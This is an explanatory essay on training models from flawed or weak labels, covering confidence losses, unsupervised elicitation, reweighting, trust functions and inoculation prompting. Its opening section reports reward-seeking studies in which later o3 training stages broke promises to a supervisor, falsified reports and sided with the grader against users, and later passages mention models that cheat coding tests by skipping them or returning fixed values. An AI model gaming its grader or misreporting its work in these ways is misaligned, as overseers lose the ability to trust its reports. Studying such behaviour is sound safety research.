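A model can also learn that it is being graded and try to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from a model's behaviour, because a model that aims to help its users and one that aims for a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

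The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader as preferring one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users as preferring the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy followed the style it believed the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking. The preferences had to conflict because a model told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

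Across four saved stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, later stages of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, averaged over 14 coding tests. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less when neither party was the grader.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the other way around.

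| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test involving falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

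Reward-seeking differs from absorbing a surface cue. A student that has learned to favour long answers will do so whoever is judging, and we can expose the habit by padding an answer. A reward-seeking model writes long answers only while it predicts the grader will favour them. If it learns that the grader checks facts, it can switch immediately, without new labels, and a padding test it recognises as strict would not expose its behaviour. Training on corrected labels could weaken the first student's habit, but Højmark and colleagues argue that it might only teach the reward-seeking model what the new grader rewards.

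Models can also exploit a grader without reasoning about the grader. A model that has learned to insert a command to skip difficult software tests may be following a narrow habit, much like relying on a keyword. To see whether cheating accompanies broader reward-seeking, the researchers tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Similar training apparently increased sensitivity to the grader far more in gpt-oss-120b.

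In the o3 experiments, the researchers described an automatic code grader and chose its preferences themselves, so the results do not show that reward-seeking models copy human mistakes. But a model that adapts to whatever its grader rewards could also adapt to a human rater's weaknesses, including ones that never appeared as a pattern in its training labels.

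## Can the student's own knowledge override the cue?

A pretrained student may already understand the target concept better than its supervisor does. The confidence loss uses this by giving the student's own predictions some weight against the weak labels. Other methods drop the weak labels and either have the student label the data itself or train it on easier questions that people can answer reliably. All these methods depend on salience, which is how readily the student picks a feature out of its input, so they can fail if the cue is more salient than the concept.

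### How the confidence loss treats a wrong label

Let f be the probability that the student gives to "favourable" for a film review, and let w be the probability that the supervisor gives. Let h be the student's own verdict, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If CE(f, y) is the log loss of f against a target y, the loss that Burns and colleagues used is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

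The weight α sets how much the student's verdict counts. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended target:

target = (1 − α)w + αh

The review complaining that a brilliant cast was wasted on a dull script is unfavourable, but the film rule labels it favourable, so w is 1. Suppose α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5. If the student leans towards the truth, with f = 0.3, then h is 0 and the target is 0.25. Training lowers f from 0.3 to 0.25, so the student keeps its correct answer. Ordinary training would have pushed f towards 1.

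Now suppose the student leans towards the cue, with f = 0.6. Then h is 1, the target is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the student grows more confident in the wrong answer, as it would in ordinary training. If the supervisor is less certain, the added term pushes the student further towards the wrong answer than ordinary training would. With w = 0.7, the target is 0.7 in ordinary training, but 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75, or about 0.93, with the confidence loss.

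The student's early leaning therefore matters a great deal, and the weak labels shape it first. For their largest students, Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. When the student disagrees with a label as certain as the film rule's, the target stays above one half until α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training. The ideal learner described earlier lost a million-to-one preference for sentiment after about 28 of the rule's reviews. On a large dataset, a student could switch to the keyword before the added term had enough weight to prevent it. For smaller students, α stopped at 0.5, which is only enough to lower the target to one half when the student disagrees with a fully certain label.

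The threshold doesn't help either. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive, which assumes balanced classes. If half the reviews are favourable and the film rule's mistakes are evenly divided, half the reviews also contain "brilliant", so the word and the sentiment both satisfy this assumption.

The results fit this account. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, their answers matched the true labels more often than the supervisor's labels. These students often became more accurate early in ordinary training, so they probably favoured the correct answers when the added term took effect. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the loss recovered little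 of the gap.

The loss can still help against a cue that the supervisor follows only partly, as Liu and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

### Labels that the student makes for itself

Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw a concept out of a pretrained model without task labels. An early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a linear probe to the model's activations, searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores.

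Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a whole dataset. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = a × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example, the prompt contains all the other labelled examples, and the model gives a probability to the remaining label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A contradiction is a pair of labels that cannot both be right, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. The weight a starts at 50.

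There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to an example that already has a label. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples, and give this one the label that the model considers more likely.
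4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d ÷ T), where T shrinks as the search continues.
6. Repeat from step 2, then use the finished labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds, so a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at first and a 21% chance later. Keeping some of these changes lets the search escape from a bad start.

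The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models on three tasks. The last column gives the result of training on true labels for the first two tasks and on ordinary human labels for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | True or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
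| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM's labels worked nearly as well as true labels and better than human labels. In prompts, they also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, perhaps because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

But these tasks may be too easy a test. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods did almost as well. On Alpaca, prompting Llama with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of prompting it with several true labels. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their Alpaca run, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%. They expect such methods to work poorly where people hold false beliefs that are consistent and salient to the model.

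Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored poems that mention the sun.

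This failure is partly reassuring. The preference for "sun" is a keyword rule much like the film rule, and a student trained on labels that follow it would probably learn the word quickly. ICM doesn't use those labels, so nothing leads it to favor a keyword that affects only the supervisor's judgments.

ICM has no such protection from a cue that the student itself finds salient. Suppose a model could predict each label with 95% confidence if all the labels followed length, but with only 80% confidence if they all followed correctness. ICM would then favor the length labels, because they would score about 0.17 nats higher per example on mutual predictability (ln 0.95 − ln 0.80) and would also pass a consistency check on pairs of answers, since two answers cannot each be longer than the other.

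### When the most salient feature is the wrong one

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a salient feature competes with the truth. They used Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. Some methods only prompted the model. One of these, "bootstrapped" prompting, uses the model's answers from one round as labelled examples in the next. Other methods, including CCS and PCA, fitted probes to the model's activations. PCA finds the direction in which the activations for "true" and "false" versions of a claim differ most.

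The first test used GSM8K. Each prompt contained a question with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to identify the correct one. The researchers attached a feature to one of the two solutions at random.

| Feature | What the researchers added | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by over 10 points |
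| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | A rewrite in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

None of the features predicted which solution was correct, so a method that followed one completely would score 50%. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy did the most harm because it was the most salient to the model, but they infer the salience from the same results it is supposed to explain. A professor's answer is also usually good evidence, so a model that follows it may be trying to find the truth, even though the professor's answer was uninformative in this dataset.

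The other two tests used features that were already in the text. LIAR is a collection of political statements, each with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the facts, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that matched the leaning better.

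Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. In both tests, most methods found a different concept from the one named in the instructions. On LIAR, part of the reason may be that a model with 8 billion parameters lacks the knowledge to judge whether many of the statements are true.

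A model can also rely on a salient feature when there is no correct answer to find. A summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes a test that mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political opinion. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Combining several predictors

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined up to 256 random probes or PCA directions and tried two ways of weighting them. The first added each probe to the ensemble, reversing its answers unless they matched the ensemble's on more than half of the examples. This method cannot help much if most of the probes respond to the same cue.

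The second method gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy task with true labels. The weights were proportional to e^((AUC − 0.5) ÷ 0.1), so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 on the easy task counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. The researchers also trained single probes on a mixture of the CCS loss and true labels from the easy task.

Combining predictors helped on some datasets but not others. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to favour factual correctness on LIAR, but they failed on Civil Comments. Bootstrapped prompting worked on Civil Comments but not on LIAR. A trainer with no true labels for the target task could not tell which method to trust. Another proposed remedy, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, barely improved CCS or PCA on the sycophancy test.

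None of these experiments had a weak supervisor. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes without fine-tuning any model on weak labels. They found that the wrong feature can be selected because it is salient, even when no label favours it. They note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those in their study, which is a reason to expect the same weakness in those methods. No later study appears to have repeated the tests with students fine-tuned on a biased supervisor's labels.

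### Training on easier questions

A trainer can also avoid a supervisor's mistakes by using only questions that the supervisor can answer. The trainer hopes that the student will learn the concept from true labels on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) gave early support for this idea. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, did almost as well on college problems when its prompt contained ten easy examples, such as third-grade problems, as when it contained ten college problems.

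Burns and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, the researchers trained models on a fixed number of examples, all with true labels. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, although large models often did well with easy ones alone.

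True labels also don't rule out a shortcut. If the longer answer is right on every easy question, the training set has no examples where length and correctness conflict, so the student could learn to follow either one. Which one it learns would then depend on which feature is easier to use, a property Hermann and colleagues call availability.

Canavan and colleagues included a probe trained on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. Its training labels were all correct and unrelated to politics, but its predictions on LIAR still followed political leaning. It did much better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, it reached an AUC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUC was only 0.67. Other methods did poorly on this task even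 with balanced data, which the researchers attribute partly to salient features such as answer length in their summary.

### What a student still knows after biased training

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) come closest to combining biased labels with a search for the student's own knowledge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong if it contained "Bob". In one dataset, the model had to say whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's labels came from a rule based on negation words such as "not" and "never".

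The researchers then tested whether a probe could find the right answers inside a model that was giving Bob's wrong ones. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success with an AUC-based version of PGR, where 0 matches a probe trained on Bob's labels and 1 matches a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts.

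| Probe | Data for fitting the probe | PGR, average | PGR, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, without labels | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| CCS | All questions, without labels | 0.15 | −0.04 |

So these models could follow a keyword rule in their answers and still represent the truth in their activations. The best probe, given true labels for only the easy questions, recovered three-quarters of the gap on average. CCS was fitted without true labels. When the researchers fitted it to all the questions, it recovered none of the gap under the keyword rule, even though they used true labels afterward to decide which end of its scale meant "true".

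The experiment was an easier case than the film rule would be, because each model also received correct labels in Alice's prompts, including on hard questions. Those labels encouraged the model to keep representing the truth. Training a student only on keyword labels would not encourage this, and Hermann and Lampinen found that training suppresses features a model doesn't use. A probe also leaves the student's own answers unchanged, so a trainer would have to use the probe's outputs instead or train the student on them.

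### Weighing the label against the student's first guess

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on chat preferences, and several of the methods the agents found use the student's knowledge directly. One method first collects the student's own verdict, using several prompts, before any training. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example and combines this estimate with the student's verdict by Bayes' rule.

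Suppose the student initially gives the "brilliant cast" review a 70% chance of being unfavourable, while the supervisor labels it favourable. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on such reviews, the odds that the review is unfavourable are (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.58, or a probability of 37%, so the revised answer is favourable. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 61% and the revised answer is unfavourable. The method trains the student on these revised probabilities, then uses the trained student to revise them again. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

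Another method reached a PGR of 0.93. It fitted a CCS probe to the student's activations and gave much less weight to examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed. This would remove most of the film rule's conflict examples if the probe tracked sentiment, but none of them if it tracked the keyword. A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, prioritized labels about which the supervisor was moderately uncertain, on the theory that a very confident label may come from a shortcut.

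These figures don't show whether the methods can overcome a strong cue, because the agents optimised overall PGR and the supervisor was an ordinary small model. The methods also need a student that makes strong predictions before training. When the researchers transferred two of the agents' methods to new tasks, one that relied heavily on these predictions worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the predictions were much weaker. The Bayesian method, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, gained only half a point, which is within the noise, because the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels.

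## How can a trainer detect the cue and weaken it?

A trainer can look for a cue in the weak labels or in the student's answers. Three of the four tests below require the trainer to guess what the cue is, and the fourth requires far more true labels.

| Test | Suspected cue | True labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the weak labels from the cue alone | Needed | Helpful | Whether the cue could explain the labels |
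| Edit the cue and compare the student's answers | Needed | Not needed | Whether the student uses the cue |
| Score the student on conflict examples | Needed | A few dozen conflict examples | How often the cue misleads the student |
| Train a second student on randomly flipped labels | Not needed | Enough for training | How much accuracy the pattern of errors costs |

### Testing the film reviews

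Suppose a trainer suspects the word "brilliant" and builds a classifier whose only input is whether the word appears. It predicts 100% of the film rule's labels, 90% of the small supervisor's, and 68% of those from the annotator who makes random errors. A score of 100% nearly identifies the rule. The 90% is harder to interpret, because a good cue also predicts true labels. A sample of true labels would show that the word matches the true sentiment in only 70% of the small supervisor's reviews, so the supervisor's labels follow the word more closely than the true labels do.

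This test misses features that only indicate where the errors are, such as question length when a supervisor mislabels the longest questions. To find such features, the trainer would need true labels and would have to predict which weak labels are wrong.

The labels show what a student could have learned, but only the student's answers show what it did learn. The trainer could take 100 favourable reviews that contain "brilliant", replace the word with "superb", and count how many answers change. A third test scores the student on 50 conflict examples with true labels. Four of the imaginary students from the start would give these results:

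| What the student does | Answers changed by the edit, out of 100 | Correct conflict examples, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the keyword | 100 | 0 |
| Follows the keyword on half the conflict examples | 50 | 25 |
| Follows sentiment, slips on one review in ten | Few | 45 |
| Follows sentiment without slips | 0 | 50 |

The middle two students have the same overall accuracy, 90%, but both tests separate them. A student that slips may change its answer after any edit, so the trainer should also make a harmless edit, such as replacing "film" with "movie", and subtract the answer changes it causes.

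The edit has to remove the cue without changing the target concept. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) did this for Waterbirds by putting the birds on a plain grey background. The worst-group accuracy of a standard model rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the backgrounds had caused most of its errors on that group. But a blank can still act as a cue. In another of the paper's datasets, the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of the image. Blacking it out could make the image look more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

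Conflict examples make up a fifth of the film reviews, so finding 50 would require true labels for about 250 random reviews. At the 5% share in Waterbirds, it would take about 1,000 images. A score of 25 out of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so 50 examples are enough to tell a student that follows the keyword half the time from a good one, but not a student at 80% from one at 90%.

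In the fourth test, the trainer randomly flips true labels until they are as inaccurate as the weak labels, then trains one student on each set. The flips should also confuse the same classes as often as the weak labels do, as in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. If the student trained on the weak labels does much worse, it is probably learning the supervisor's errors. A trainer with that many true labels could simply train on them, so this test makes most sense as a pilot before a supervisor labels a much larger collection.

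### Why held-out weak labels cannot reveal the problem

A score on held-out weak labels measures only agreement with the supervisor, so it favours the student that learned the keyword over the one that learned sentiment. Holding out more labels does not change this.

Burns and colleagues' results show how much a trainer can lose by using weak labels to decide when to stop training. On language tasks, stopping at the best point according to true labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping at the best point according to weak labels raised it by only about 5 points, a third of the possible gain.

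### Balancing the cue against the labels

Once the trainer knows the cue, the obvious remedy is to reweight the examples until the cue no longer predicts the weak label. This works well on the small supervisor's 1,000 reviews. The label matches the word on 900 of them, and 200 of those labels are wrong. It contradicts the word on the other 100, and all of those labels are correct. If each of the 100 counts nine times, the two groups have equal weight. The share of labels that match the word then falls from 90% to 50%, while the share that match the sentiment rises from 80% to 89% (1,600 out of 1,800).

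Weighting the reviews this way makes the effective dataset smaller. Because 100 reviews carry half of the weight, the weighted set provides about as much information as 360 equally weighted reviews.

Reweighting can't make the seed word and the label independent under the film rule, because the rule's label always matches the word and there are no conflicting examples to weight more heavily. The trainer would have to add correctly labelled examples in which the word suggests the wrong label, or change the inputs, for example by deleting the seed word.

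Balancing also depends on having correct labels among those that contradict the cue. Suppose the small supervisor accidentally mislabels 50 ordinary reviews. Those labels contradict the word too, so the reweighting increases their weight along with that of the 100 correct ones. Sentiment then matches only 72% of the weighted labels.

### When extra weight multiplies the errors

Several methods try to achieve this balance without knowing the cue. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. With true labels, the first model's mistakes are often conflict examples, so repeating them pushes the second model towards the concept.

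With the film rule's labels, the method does nothing if the first model follows "brilliant", because that model fits every label and leaves no mistakes to repeat. The method does harm if the first model reads sentiment, because that model "misclassifies" exactly the 200 reviews with wrong labels. If the second dataset contains each of those reviews five times, sentiment matches only 800 of its 1,800 labels, or 44%, while the word still matches them all.

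Even random label errors can ruin the method. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) flips some of the Waterbirds training labels at random and measures accuracy on the worst group. It proposes END as an alternative to the method.

| Labels flipped | Standard training | Just Train Twice | END |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
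| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 81.8% |

A rough count explains the collapse. Waterbirds has 4,555 ordinary training images and 240 in the minority group. Suppose the first model judges only by background and 20% of the labels are wrong. Its predictions will then disagree with about 192 correct labels on minority images and about 911 wrong labels on ordinary ones, so 83% of the examples to be repeated are mislabelled. If each of these examples appears more than four times in the second model's training data, wrong labels outnumber right ones even among the ordinary images. In the experiment, average accuracy at this noise level was 13.5%, far below what guessing would give, so the second model had mostly learned to give the opposite answer.

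END repeats the examples on which its first model is most uncertain. Uncertainty depends on the model's prediction, not the label, so randomly flipping an example's label does not make it more likely to be chosen, provided the model has not memorised it. Oh and colleagues discourage memorising with a loss that is robust to wrong labels, and they also penalise overconfidence. Up to 30% of the images END selected came from the minority group, which makes up 5% of the training set.

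But END would probably fail on the film rule as well. A student that relies on both the word and the sentiment is most uncertain when they conflict, and the rule mislabels all of those examples. The confident-subset retraining that Liu and colleagues propose does the reverse and discards uncertain examples. The right approach depends on whether the supervisor labels most conflict examples correctly, which neither method can check without true labels.

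A trainer can use a small trusted set as the target when deciding how much each of the other training examples should count, as *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) does. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels on those other examples were wrong, and almost all mislabelled minority examples received a weight near zero. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the trusted set.

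### Combining supervisors with different cues

A second supervisor can expose the first one's errors if it relies on a different cue. Suppose three keyword rules use different words, each is 80% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two rules are, which happens 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. Sentiment therefore matches 90% of the majority-vote labels, while each keyword rule matches only 84%. A student could still match every label by learning all three words and counting the votes, but that is a more complicated shortcut than looking for one word.

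The benefit disappears if the supervisors rely on the same cue. For example, rules based on "brilliant", "superb" and "masterpiece" would all misread the same sarcastic review. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors give no information about an error they all share, even though that error can change how much weight each supervisor should get.

They also show that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best to learn from. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 1, all of which the student can represent, and supervisor B has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 0.1. If their errors are unrelated, the usual way to combine their labels weights each supervisor by the inverse of its total error, which gives A five-sixths of the weight. The student then inherits an error of (5/6)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 0.1, or about 0.70. Weighting each supervisor by the inverse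 of only the error the student can represent gives B ten-elevenths of the weight, and the inherited error falls to about 0.09.

The trainer needs true labels to find those better weights, but perhaps not many. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many independent differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved. With three supervisors, there are at most two such differences. For the linear students they study, the size of the representation doesn't affect how many labels are needed.

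The evidence from language models is mixed. *Trust Functions* includes a test in which students learned only from questions on which two weak supervisors agreed. On general-knowledge questions, OLMo2-13B reached 76.7% accuracy this way, compared with 74.7% when it learned from a random selection of weak labels. But Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.1%, and two other Qwen students also did worse. The supervisors were not chosen to rely on different cues, and two small language models may well make many of the same mistakes.

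### Filtering labels by estimated reliability

The main method in *Trust Functions* uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether each weak label is correct. A small network, the trust function, reads the activations at the end of the supervisor's answer. It learns from a set of questions with true labels, then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions without true labels. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

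For general knowledge, the network learned from one collection of questions and scored answers from five others. About 98% of the labels it selected were correct. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of labels.

| Task | Supervisor's accuracy | Student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
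| General knowledge | 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 4.3% | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Trusted labels were nearly as good as true ones in most of these cases, and better for the Qwen student on chess. Part of the benefit came from which puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, Qwen3-14B still scored 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but matching the difficulty alone didn't help the larger students.

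A few true labels from the new task can also set the cut-off. If n labelled examples score above a threshold and a fraction r of their weak labels are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

With 400 examples, 3% of them wrong, and δ = 0.05, the limit is 3% + 6.1% = 9.1%. In one test with a target of 10%, this rule kept 16.1% of the pool, and the actual error rate stayed below the target. The guarantee weakens somewhat when a trainer tries many thresholds and picks the best.

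The experiments did not plant a cue. If the training data did contain one, correct labels alone would not remove it. Suppose a perfect filter keeps only the 800 reviews that the film rule labels correctly. Word and sentiment agree on all of them, so both match every label, and which one the student learns depends on its own biases. Any mislabelled reviews that slip through would have labels that match the word and not the sentiment. The same filter helps much more with the small supervisor's labels. It keeps 700 ordinary reviews and the 100 correctly labelled conflict examples, so sentiment matches 100% of the labels and the word only 87.5%.

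The method also requires access to the supervisor's activations, so it can't be used when the supervisor is a keyword list or a human rater. Trust functions worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Retraining the last layer

A student that relies on the cue may still represent the concept internally. In that case the trainer can keep most of the network unchanged and replace only its last layer, which turns features into an answer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version, deep feature reweighting, they freeze the trained network and fit a new linear classifier on a small, correctly labelled set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common.

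For the film reviews, the trainer might collect 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable reviews with "brilliant", and the same numbers without it. Each type of conflict example makes up a tenth of all reviews, so this would require true labels for about 500 random reviews. In the balanced set, the word predicts the true label correctly only half the time, so using it doesn't help a classifier.

The method depends on how well the model still represents the concept after the first round of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by removing every minority image, so that the background predicted all the training labels. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but the model could still recognise the birds. It reached 94% on grey backgrounds, about as good as a model trained on balanced data.

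Training a new last layer has a limit, which appeared in tests on images made of two halves. The top half showed the cue, a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed the target, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the cue predicted every label, an ordinary model followed it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. When the cue predicted 95% or 99% of the labels, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three targets.

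The concept matched every training label in those experiments. The film rule's labels contradict it on 200 reviews, which gives a student a reason to drop sentiment. Burns and colleagues come closer to this case, because they fine-tuned their students on wrong labels from a small model. On a selection of language tasks, they compared three ways of using true labels:

| Training | Average accuracy |
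|---|---|
| Linear probe on true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the flawed labels made the true answers easier to read from the student's features and closed 60% of the gap between a probe and full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues compared training methods, not numbers of true labels, so the result doesn't show how few true labels would be enough. A student that has learned a keyword perfectly might also keep less of the concept than one trained on a small model's labels.

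Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested deep feature reweighting on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. The method could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes variants that don't require recording the cue, such as balancing only the classes. A trainer with a weak supervisor would still need true class labels for these variants, because a new layer fitted to the film rule's labels would learn the word again.

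### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions but not the labels. The trainer adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, then removes it before using the model. For the film rule, the trainer might instruct the student to mark a review as favourable if it contains "brilliant".

The instruction is meant to account for the label, so that training changes the student less. Suppose a student that judges by sentiment gives a probability of 0.2 to the rule's wrong label on the "brilliant cast" review. With log loss, the push to raise that probability is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.8 here. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.98, the push falls to 0.02. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar explanation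 and finds that only prompts that describe the unwanted trait work.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a cue much like the ones here. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, selecting the reviews so that all those mentioning ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all the others scored 2 or less. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the skewed selection. Prompts that specified exactly which reviews score higher worked better than vague ones, and prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse.

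The restaurant scores were true, so the fault lay in the skewed selection of examples and not in the supervisor. Another experiment by Wichers and colleagues is closer to the film rule. They trained a model only on programming solutions that cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Balancing could not have helped, because the training data contained no genuine solutions to give more weight.

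But the model in that experiment could still learn useful skills from the cheating solutions, such as writing valid code. A prompt that states the film rule would fully explain every label. Training would then put little pressure on the student to learn the keyword, but also little pressure to learn about sentiment, so the student would rely on what it had learned earlier.

The trainer also has to know the cue well enough to describe it, and the prompt's exact wording matters. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. For the ambiance cue, this measure predicted success well, with a correlation of 0.90. The check fails if the model ignores or refuses the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters*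 (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, perhaps because the models refused. Models should be less likely to refuse a request to judge by one word.

Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may not come from naming the cue. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven earlier set-ups and found that a fixed, irrelevant sentence in the training prompt could also suppress what the model had learned when the sentence was removed, because the model had tied its new behaviour to the prompt. Inoculation prompts sometimes suppressed wanted traits in the same way. Varying the wording during training often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too. A trainer should therefore compare an inoculated student with one trained under an unrelated prompt,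 and check that both still do the task.

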